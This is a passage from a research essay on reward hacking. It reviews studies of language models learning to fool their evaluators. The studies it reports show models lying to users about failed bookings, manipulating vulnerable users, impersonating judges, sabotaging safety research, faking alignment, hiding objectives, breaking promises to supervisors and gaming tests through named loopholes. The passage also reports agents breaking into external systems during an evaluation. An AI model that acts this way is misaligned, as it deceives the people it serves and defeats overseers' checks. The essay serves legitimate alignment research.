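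How the study applies to another training setup therefore depends first on what information the policy and the evaluator each have. If the policy can find the correct answer and the evaluator can check it, the corrected run is the better guide. If neither is possible, the original result is more relevant, although the policy may then be producing convincing guesses without information showing that they are false.

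### Singling out users who can be manipulated

Mistakes can also be concentrated among particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models, without fitting a reward model. In each round, the policy talked to users, and training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

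In one of four kinds of conversation, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In the other three, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political views. The model had already been through safety training and rarely did most of these things at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

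For these first results, the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. They then dropped that assumption for the therapy-like conversations, adding background details that made some users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others seem independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up just 2 percent of users, the policy learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

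Simple arithmetic shows why it had to be selective. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anyone else. A policy that encouraged everyone would average

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

Training would remove that general tendency. But a policy that can identify the vulnerable users gains a point every time it manipulates one of them. Lapses can therefore be rare overall but reliable in a context the policy recognises, which weakens the argument that occasional rewards are too infrequent to matter. This can happen without a reward model, because the vulnerable users themselves reward manipulation consistently.

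As shard theory would predict, one kind of background detail activates the resulting disposition and another doesn't. But a single computation could still produce this pattern. The policy might estimate, for every user, whether harmful encouragement would earn approval, and act on that estimate. Or it might have a separate habit that descriptions of gullible people trigger. Both would produce the same behaviour here because the researchers used the same kind of cue throughout, so distinguishing them would require users with a different weakness, or a new task. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits learned in other settings carried over to new tasks, which is some evidence of wider transfer.

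The researchers also let the trained policies write hidden reasoning, which training hadn't used. Some of it was consistent with strategic manipulation, but its most noticeable feature was that it justified whatever behaviour had earned reward. That fits a learned habit followed by a rationalisation at least as well as it fits a plan to fool the user.

Mixing standard safety data into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the policies' scores on safety tests. Using language-model judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the policy learned subtler manipulation instead. The consistency reply predicts this kind of switch if the policy searches for whatever an evaluator will miss. Tyre's more gradual account also predicts it, because filtering out crude manipulation leaves the subtle examples for training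 to reinforce.

Because the study used simulated users, its findings may not apply to real ones. The researchers acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic, and they chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour. Their result most strongly supports the claim that a policy can find a small, recognisable group of users whose ratings reward manipulation.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

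OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

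If this account is right, two reward signals disagreed about sycophancy, and a change in their relative influence was enough to alter the model's behaviour. Suppose a flattering reply loses half a point on the main signal and gains one point on the user signal. If the user signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by

w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.5 = 1.5w − 0.5

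Flattery increases the combined reward once w exceeds one third, even though neither signal scores it any differently. The episode therefore fits the average-reward account without any special role for consistency. It also shows that patterns in real users' approval can affect a widely used model, and that the usual measures can fail to detect the effect.

We can't learn much more about the cause from this case, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. To fix the problem, the company changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the earlier version, so we don't know whether the updated model would have lost its sycophancy if training had continued with a corrected reward.

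### Using the evaluator as an experiment

Researchers can learn more by changing the evaluator and retraining the policy. The consistency reply claims both that a reward model can raise the average reward for an exploit and that giving this reward regularly makes the exploit more dangerous. Most remedies affect the average, so their success provides little evidence about the second claim.

| Change to the evaluator | Average reward for an exploit | Regularity of that reward |
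|---|---|---|
| Combine several fixed reward models | Falls if the models disagree about it | Stays high |
| Refit the reward model between rounds | Falls if the new data penalise it | Falls, because the score can change between rounds |
| Add an opponent that criticises each output | Falls if the criticism is effective | Falls, because the score depends on the criticism |
| Add or remove random noise in the scores | Stays the same | Falls or rises |

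If training produces misleading outputs mainly because the reward model's scores are consistent, combining fixed reward models should reduce those outputs less than the effect on average scores would suggest. In that case, adding noise to the scores should also reduce misleading outputs, even though the average reward stays the same.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose one of five reward models has accidentally learned to give a certain phrase two extra points, and the other four give it none. The average bonus is then 0.4 points, and the lowest is zero. But if all five have learned from the same raters to score polished fabrications 0.62 points above honest summaries, the average gap and the lowest gap are both 0.62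 points.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model and found that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When the researchers selected the best of many answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members prevented over-optimisation. Simple averaging did not prevent it when the training labels contained 25 percent noise. Under reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small Kullback–Leibler penalty.

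These ensembles were still fixed, consistent evaluators. They helped because they lowered the scores of outputs that only some members overrated. This is evidence that the size of the undeserved reward matters, and against the idea that consistent scoring is harmful in itself.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward model ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors. Rater mistakes that follow a pattern are likely to persist in the same way if all the members learn from the same comparisons.

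Averaging can't remove the error that ensemble members share. If the members' errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging k members leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, five members leave 60 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 50 percent. Disagreement between members also can't reveal a mistake that they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons for people to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

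Replacing a biased reward model with an unbiased one doesn't always solve the problem either. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training can amplify a policy's bias even when the reward model doesn't share it, if the policy's biased outputs also tend to be its better ones.

### Refitting the reward model

Developers can also refit the reward model between rounds of training, using feedback on the policy's latest outputs. But if raters still can't detect an exploit, the new comparisons may reinforce the same mistake.

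*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this process in AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark with known preferences. Over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to those preferences. The study links the improvement to greater accuracy, which fits the average-reward account better than the idea that changing the reward model helps by making rewards less predictable. However, less predictable rewards might help even without greater accuracy, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

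Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how far the developers could optimise. Other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The growth rule from the earlier calculation offers a simpler explanation for this than an entrenched disposition to exploit the evaluator. When an exploit appears in 99.9 percent of outputs, the policy hardly ever produces the honest alternative for training to reward, so the factor p(1 − p) in that rule is about 250 times smaller than when the exploit appears in half of them. A simple habit could therefore persist long after the reward model stopped favouring it.

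### Debate against a language-model judge

Google DeepMind's experiments with debate show how quickly a policy can learn to exploit an evaluator. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. The judge was a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that rewarded true correctness.

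When the policy trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. The policy used authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, sometimes declared a problem flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of its outputs contained these comments 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

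In an accompanying post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a policy trained alone learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. Hacking happened faster when the judge was weakened or was asked to choose between two solutions, as raters usually do in RLHF.

No human rater's mistakes entered this training directly, so the experiment tests what a policy does with an exploitable evaluator, not where the evaluator's errors came from. It gives some support to the idea that a judge's errors extend across many cases. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the ability to solve problems generalised much less well to new questions, but the ability to win the judge's approval suffered less. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses may be more alike across questions than mathematical skills are. But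 all the questions were mathematical, and a policy could exploit the judge with a single habit, such as impersonating it, if the same sort of comment works on most problems.

In the debate version, a second copy of the policy, called Bob, criticised each solution before the judge voted. Bob earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The two roles shared one set of weights and trained together. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when training rewarded true correctness. That is about 45 percent of the available improvement:

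(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained accurate for much longer. When the judge was weakened, letting the solver answer the criticism helped further.

But Bob was a dishonest critic. He used bold type and capital letters, and he made up quotations when arguing before the weakened judge. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge, and accuracy collapsed, so the researchers had to cap his contributions at 150 words or fewer. An opponent therefore helps only if the criticism makes false solutions less rewarding than true ones.

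These results fit both explanations of reward hacking. Bob's criticism lowers the average reward for a bad solution and makes the reward less consistent, since the same solution can face a different attack each time. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. The higher peak suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation.

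Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, unless something is added to prevent it. In one preliminary result, critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave no improvement over training the solver alone, which suggests that an evaluator that keeps changing may help. But these critics may also have been less skilled at finding errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the evaluator.

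### Changing only the consistency

None of these studies varied the evaluator's consistency while holding the average rate of mistakes fixed. The noisy labels in the ensemble experiments changed the number of mistakes. Refitting and debate changed both the average reward for exploits and how consistently exploits were rewarded. The experiment with equal expected fines in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* comes closer, but it tested penalties instead of rewards.

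The debate setup allows a controlled test of the effect of reward consistency, because the judge votes several times on each solution. Training otherwise identical policies with different numbers of votes would change how consistent the rewards are without changing their average. For example, if the judge approves a particular false solution with a probability of 0.6 per vote, the average reward is 0.6 however many votes it casts, but the standard deviation falls from 0.49 with one vote to 0.17 with eight and 0.06 with 64.

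More votes would also make the reward for honest solutions steadier, which could improve honest learning. A cleaner version would plant a known exploit and add noise only to its reward. One group of policies would receive 0.5 every time they used the exploit, and another would receive 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The researchers would use large batches and avoid dividing rewards by their standard deviation, since that can itself favour a steady reward. If the exploit spread equally fast in both groups, the average reward would be enough to explain its growth. If it spread much faster under the steady reward, the steadiness itself would be contributing to its growth.

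A second experiment could test what happens when raters' mistakes follow a pattern. Researchers would create two sets of comparisons, each with raters wrongly preferring an invented citation 20 percent of the time. They would scatter the mistakes at random in one set and concentrate them on polished citations in the other. They would then fit a reward model to each set and train copies of the same policy against the two models. The reward for a polished invention could differ between the models, so this experiment would measure the combined effect of the pattern and the reward model. Training another policy directly on each set of simulated ratings would show how much of that effect came from the reward model.

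## Testing whether the model learns one general way to fool evaluators or many separate habits

A policy that often misleads its evaluator may rely on one general process or on many unrelated habits. Both produce the same outputs on familiar tasks, so researchers have to create situations where the outputs would differ. They can do this in three ways.

In a held-out test, researchers reward a policy for some exploits and then check whether it uses others that training never rewarded. For example, a policy that learned to invent citations might start writing code that passes only the visible tests. The new exploit should resemble the rewarded ones only in that the evaluator wrongly approves it, because a policy that goes from inventing papers to inventing court cases may just have a broad habit of inventing references.

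In a changed-evaluator test, researchers tell the policy that its evaluator now rewards something else, then observe its behavior before it receives any new reward. If the policy has learned a general way to fool evaluators, it should switch to whatever the new evaluator would approve, whereas habits that don't represent the evaluator should continue unchanged. The timing matters because training on the new rewards can also produce a switch by strengthening a different habit.

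In a suppression test, researchers look for a direction in the network's internal activity (a pattern across many of its units) that appears when the model exploits the evaluator, and remove it. If many unrelated exploits become rarer while the model keeps its ordinary skills, those exploits probably share a process. Researchers should find the direction using one set of exploits and measure the effect of removing it on another. They also need to remove other directions for comparison, because damaging a network can disrupt any complicated behaviour.

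### Why a dependable reward may teach only a reflex

One objection to the consistency reply is that a policy that is always rewarded for the same pattern has little incentive to model its evaluator. No study discussed here tests this objection directly.

Suppose a reward model gives polished citations extra points in every context. A policy can collect all those points by polishing every citation, and gains nothing more by working out why the reward model likes polish. In general, write r(a, c) for the extra reward that pattern a earns in context c. The advantage of working out what the evaluator will approve in each context, compared with using the best single pattern everywhere, is

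E[max over a of r(a, c)] − max over a of E[r(a, c)]

where E is the average over contexts. If polish earns 0.6 everywhere and no other pattern earns more, both terms are 0.6 and the advantage is zero. Now suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task, and a different pattern earns 0.6 in each and nothing in the others. The best single pattern then earns only 0.06 on average, while a policy that works out which pattern will pay earns 0.6.

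A policy that had learned ten separate habits, each triggered by its own kind of task, would also earn 0.6. A general process would then earn more only on unfamiliar kinds of task. If those made up 5 percent of training, it would earn at most 0.03 points more per task on average. The incentive to model the evaluator is therefore strongest when the evaluator makes many different mistakes with a common cause and training keeps supplying new kinds of task.

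This means that two parts of the consistency reply conflict. The more uniformly a reward model rewards one pattern, the less a policy gains from a general way to fool it. Consistency could still help a policy learn to fool the evaluator, because a fixed evaluator's mistakes last long enough for the policy to learn them. The reply is therefore most plausible for an evaluator that is predictable but has many different weaknesses.

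Some of the earlier experiments fit the objection. The policy that wrote "python" to satisfy a faulty checker and the one that impersonated Google DeepMind's fixed judge each learned a single trick that reliably earned a high reward and used it nearly everywhere.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give a reason to expect something more general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they argue that tracking what a grader prefers scores well in many environments, so more reinforcement learning should make models more likely to find this strategy. This argument relies on varied environments, which supports the objection's claim that variety matters more than a single dependable reward.

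### Models that learn about their evaluator from documents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built a model that exploited many weaknesses of reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

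The model also exploited biases that its later training had never rewarded, so it passed a held-out test. But the documents had already described those biases and attributed them all to reward models, so the model didn't have to discover that chocolate in recipes and film recommendations had a common cause. In ordinary RLHF, a policy receives only scores. It may have learned in pretraining that reward models often favour long or flattering answers, but it isn't given a list of its own reward model's weaknesses.

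The hidden-objective model shows that a policy can connect many exploits through a belief about its evaluator, but not that consistent rewards would create that connection. To test that, researchers would need to train another model with the same rewards but without the documents, and see whether it exploited the held-out biases.

Marks and colleagues used the model in an auditing game, in which four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. These features helped show that the model's behaviour was related to reward-model biases. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the synthetic documents too, so a relevant feature might reflect what the model had read without helping to produce the exploits.

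In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the same documents. They kept five biases out of the later training, discarding any example where one of them was relevant. For each remaining prompt, they sampled several answers and scored each by how many relevant biases it exploited. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the two highest-scoring answers more likely than the two lowest-scoring ones.

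This training increased exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-out biases. The test used 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five rewarded and five held out. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well to the held-out biases. Both versions had read the same documents, so reading them was not enough to produce the full effect. The difference may be because comparing good and bad answers isolates what the high-scoring ones have in common, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

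A further round of training taught the model to hide its objective. One of the 52 biases was a strong penalty for answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment was itself a way to score well with the imagined reward model. Under automated questioning, the model often explained its odd habits by citing reward-model biases before this round, but almost never did so afterwards.

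Sheshadri and colleagues also found one autoencoder feature that was active on the synthetic documents and across many exploits, including unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. This autoencoder had never been trained on those documents, which removes one weakness of the original analysis. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these behaviours.

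The evidence suggests a common mechanism, but the researchers didn't suppress the feature to see whether the exploits disappeared together. The feature might only mark text as resembling something in the documents, while separate habits produce the text. In the original Llama model, it was active mainly on scientific and technical writing, including chemistry and machine learning, so it isn't specific to fooling evaluators.

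*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found similar generalisation without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned models on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, in which an assistant exploited a flawed scoring method on a small task such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write a reward function for themselves, wrote one that gave them high rewards.

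A habit of stuffing poems with keywords doesn't easily explain why the models preferred an ignorant grader, because that preference requires some idea of what graders can miss. But the models were trained to imitate examples that described how the answer would be scored, so consistent reward from a reward model can't have caused the preference. As with the hidden-objective model, the training data had already directed the models' attention to the evaluator.

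### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct changed-evaluator test would state the grader's new preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found that capable models may recognise the test and do what they think the tester wants. One model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs, then gave them ordinary tasks.

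They also had to separate pleasing the grader from pleasing the user. A model that reads that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too. To avoid this, the researchers made two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader preferred a style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy read the reverse. The difference between the copies shows which authority the model follows:

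gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate of the style when the other authority favours it

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The styles were deliberately unimportant, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each authority wanted, because a model that read about other models following the grader might simply have imitated them.

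To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But in three other kinds of coding task, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers suggest that this model's training was weaker and that the underlying model already favoured the grader. The method's results are therefore more doubtful when a model appears to favour one authority only slightly than when the gap is large.

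The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capability-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. The model followed the grader more as the run went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed flat or changed much less, so getting better at absorbing documents could not alone explain the increase. The increase was clear in two of the four main kinds of coding task, and results were mixed in the other two.

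Another experiment gave the model a reason to deceive. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When the documents said the reverse, it did so 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers found a similar difference in a second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

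This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to adjust its behaviour to what it believes an evaluator wants, including by deceiving someone. A simple habit of breaking promises wouldn't respond to a new belief about the grader. But we can't tell from the experiment which feature of training was responsible, because the researchers didn't compare the run with one whose rewards were less consistent or less varied. The run also didn't test a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

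The researchers also tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The models were making a harmless choice between two ways of writing a loop, so learning to cheat had made them more responsive to the grader in general. The much smaller increase in Kimi suggests that the starting model or the details of training matter a lot.

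The researchers point out that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general drive to please graders. They also expect the drive to depend on context, so the same model might reason about graders in programming tasks and follow simple habits in conversation.

### Exploits that move when researchers block them

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed a policy as it learned to exploit an automatic checker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. It could also pass these tests by using three loopholes: an object that compared as equal to anything, a command that ended the program early, and a file that changed how the tests ran. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check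 whether the programs actually worked.

At each stage of training, the researchers showed the policy fixed solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited checker would accept it, and what loophole would explain the difference. Language-model judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers were looking for a set of abilities they call PRIME: judging correctness, predicting the checker's verdict, and reasoning about how to exploit the checker.

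These abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Frequent hacking began at about step 164. By the end of training, about 65 percent of the policy's programs were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80 percent of the rewarded tests but scored below 10 percent on the complete ones. At step 40, the policy's reasoning described 82 percent of the fixed hacks as correct solutions, but by step 200 it described 74 percent of them as wrong.

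The abilities also helped predict future behaviour. In one group of training checkpoints, fewer than 5 percent of outputs were hacks, but the policy could often explain how hacks worked. The average hack rate reached 37 percent within 20 steps. In another group, 15 to 30 percent of outputs were hacks, but the policy could rarely explain them. The rate 20 steps later was 25 percent.

This is some evidence against the reflex objection. The loopholes were always available and the checker was fixed, so a reflex would have been enough to earn the reward, yet the policy also learned to describe the checker's weaknesses. But the questions had prompted it to think about a limited checker, and it might be able to explain an exploit without using that explanation to write one. An instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest PRIME score of those tested but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned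 models, so having the ability doesn't mean a model will use it.

The researchers next changed the checker at about step 180, when 40 percent of outputs were hacks. When they closed two loopholes and left one open, the policy concentrated on the open one. After 60 steps, hacks through that loophole made up 49 to 61 percent of all outputs, depending on which loophole was left open. The policy became better at explaining the loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more.

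Beigi and colleagues interpret this as adaptation by a general capability. But they didn't tell the policy about the change, and training continued throughout, so the experiment is weaker than a changed-evaluator test. If the policy already had a separate habit for each loophole, training would strengthen the third habit once the other two loopholes were closed. The earlier rise in explanation favours their interpretation but doesn't rule out separate habits.

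In another branch, the researchers rewarded only programs that passed the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3 percent, but the policy's ability to explain hacks barely changed. When they restored the flawed checker after 80 steps, hacking climbed back to 25 percent in 22 steps. The original run had taken 164 steps to reach that level.

The growth rule from the earlier calculation could explain the quick return without a hidden capability. With a plain policy gradient and a constant reward gap, a behaviour that starts in 0.4 percent of outputs takes about 7.4 times as long to reach 25 percent as one that starts in 3 percent. This is almost exactly the ratio between the times in the two runs. If the original policy hacked about 0.4 percent of the time, an ordinary habit that remained after training with honest rewards could return just as fast. The experiment used GRPO, which rescales rewards,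 so this calculation is only a rough guide.

A final branch replaced the checker's scores with random numbers. Hacking fell to between 4 and 7 percent, and the ability to explain hacks returned to about its original level. The researchers conclude that this ability depends on coherent rewards. The result doesn't clearly support the consistency reply, because random scores removed both the consistency of the rewards and hacking's average advantage over other outputs.

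Beigi and colleagues also came close to a suppression test. They found a direction in the network's activity for each of the three abilities. These directions still predicted the judges' scores well on types of exploit not used to find them, which suggests that different exploits share some internal representation. Removing all three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy without a checker fell only from 61 to 59 percent.

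This makes it likely that the policy used some of its information about the checker when it hacked. However, the researchers didn't report whether hacks through all three loopholes became less frequent together, and they removed three directions instead of one. If the hack rate was near its ceiling of 65 percent beforehand, about three fifths of the hacking remained. Ordinary failures also became more common, so the directions may have carried other information the policy needed.

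### Hacking with permission

Beigi and colleagues found that misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming also became more common during training, about 45 steps after the PRIME abilities appeared. A larger study had already linked reward hacking to wider misalignment and found a way to weaken the link without stopping the hacking.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used real programming environments from Anthropic's own training. The researchers taught a pretrained model about possible hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments where those hacks worked. After learning to hack, the model also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to be aligned. When given work on a safety research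 codebase, it tried to sabotage that work 12 percent of the time.

Standard RLHF made the model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own. This resembles shard theory's picture of dispositions that become active in particular contexts. But the misbehavior spread from cheating on tests to sabotage, which is much further than one would expect if the model had learned a separate habit for each loophole.

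The researchers then added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The result is evidence that consistent reward alone isn't enough to cause the wider misalignment. The model received dependable rewards for the same kinds of hack with and without permission. If those rewards were enough to produce sabotage and deception elsewhere, a sentence of permission shouldn't have made such a large difference. What the model learned depended partly on whether the context presented the hack as allowed.

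Turner's account of credit assignment can explain this. When a model hacks without permission, the computations that the reward strengthens may include a willingness to act against the developers' wishes, which can affect the model's behavior in many other situations. When the model has permission, the same hack can come from following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen that willingness.

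The permission experiment doesn't rule out a general ability to fool evaluators, though. A model could become very good at predicting what any grader will wrongly approve, use that skill whenever it has permission, and remain honest elsewhere. The experiment measured wider misalignment more directly than it measured this ability. Højmark and colleagues also note that inoculation prompting can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

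As with the hidden-objective model, the researchers gave the model information about the exploits before reinforcement learning. This made hacking easier to find and may have affected how the model interpreted it. The study is therefore good evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment, but not that a reward model's consistency would cause this in a policy that had to find the exploits unaided.

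### Hacking learned from honest answers

A model can become more likely to hack even without mistaken rewards. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner used a prompt that encouraged a model to hack, then discarded every answer in which it did. They fine-tuned the model on the honest answers without the original prompt, and it hacked more often afterwards.

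The answers were honest, but the reasoning that led to them focused more on hacking than usual. The researchers concluded that training had reinforced this reasoning along with the answers. Developers who checked only whether each final answer deserved its reward would have found no mistakes.

Shard theory can easily explain this result, because it implies that training will leave behind untidy rules of thumb, including some that didn't help the model earn reward. On this reading, the model picked up a tendency to think about hacking as a by-product. But the usual mathematics of policy gradients also implies that training will reinforce reasoning that comes before an approved answer, so shard theory isn't needed to predict this.

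The experiment can also support the view that the model learns one general way to fool evaluators. If reasoning about loopholes becomes more common even when training contains no successful hacks, later training might build on that reasoning to produce a general method. The researchers measured an increase in hacking, which is consistent with both views, and didn't test whether the same process produced different exploits. The result does show that removing every rater mistake wouldn't guarantee an honest policy.

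### Graded tests and everyday work

In August 2026, researchers and users debated why some models cheat so much more in tests than in everyday work. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. But some daily users of the model said they almost never saw it cheat.

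One explanation is that the model has learned to recognise tasks that look graded and pursues a high score mainly in those. In other tasks, it would show simpler habits left over from training, such as stock phrases. Giving the model evidence that a behaviour no longer works can help distinguish score-seeking from habit. A model that adapts to its evaluator should stop, but one with a fixed habit may agree that the user dislikes the behaviour and then repeat it.

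This explanation is similar to the reflex objection. A language-model judge that applies the same preferences to every conversation may teach a few verbal habits, whereas programming environments with many different graders give the model more reason to work out what each one rewards. If this explanation is right, the same model could pass a changed-evaluator test in programming and fail one in conversation.

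Others disputed that everyday cheating is rare, reporting that models regularly exaggerate their success or cheat in ordinary programming, especially during long tasks with little supervision. Graded tasks also tend to be longer and more autonomous, so length and autonomy, rather than grading, might explain the difference. But some evidence from models' internals suggests that they track grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently. Pushing its activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

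Anthropic's result is closer to a suppression test than users' reports are, but a fall in reward doesn't show whether several exploits disappeared together. To test the grading explanation, researchers could give a model the same task with and without signs that someone will score it, keeping the task's length and the amount of supervision the same.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the agents seem to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. This fits a policy that models its evaluator. But the scorer was part of the evaluation, and one incident can't show whether the behavior came from a reward model, automatic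 checks or other training.
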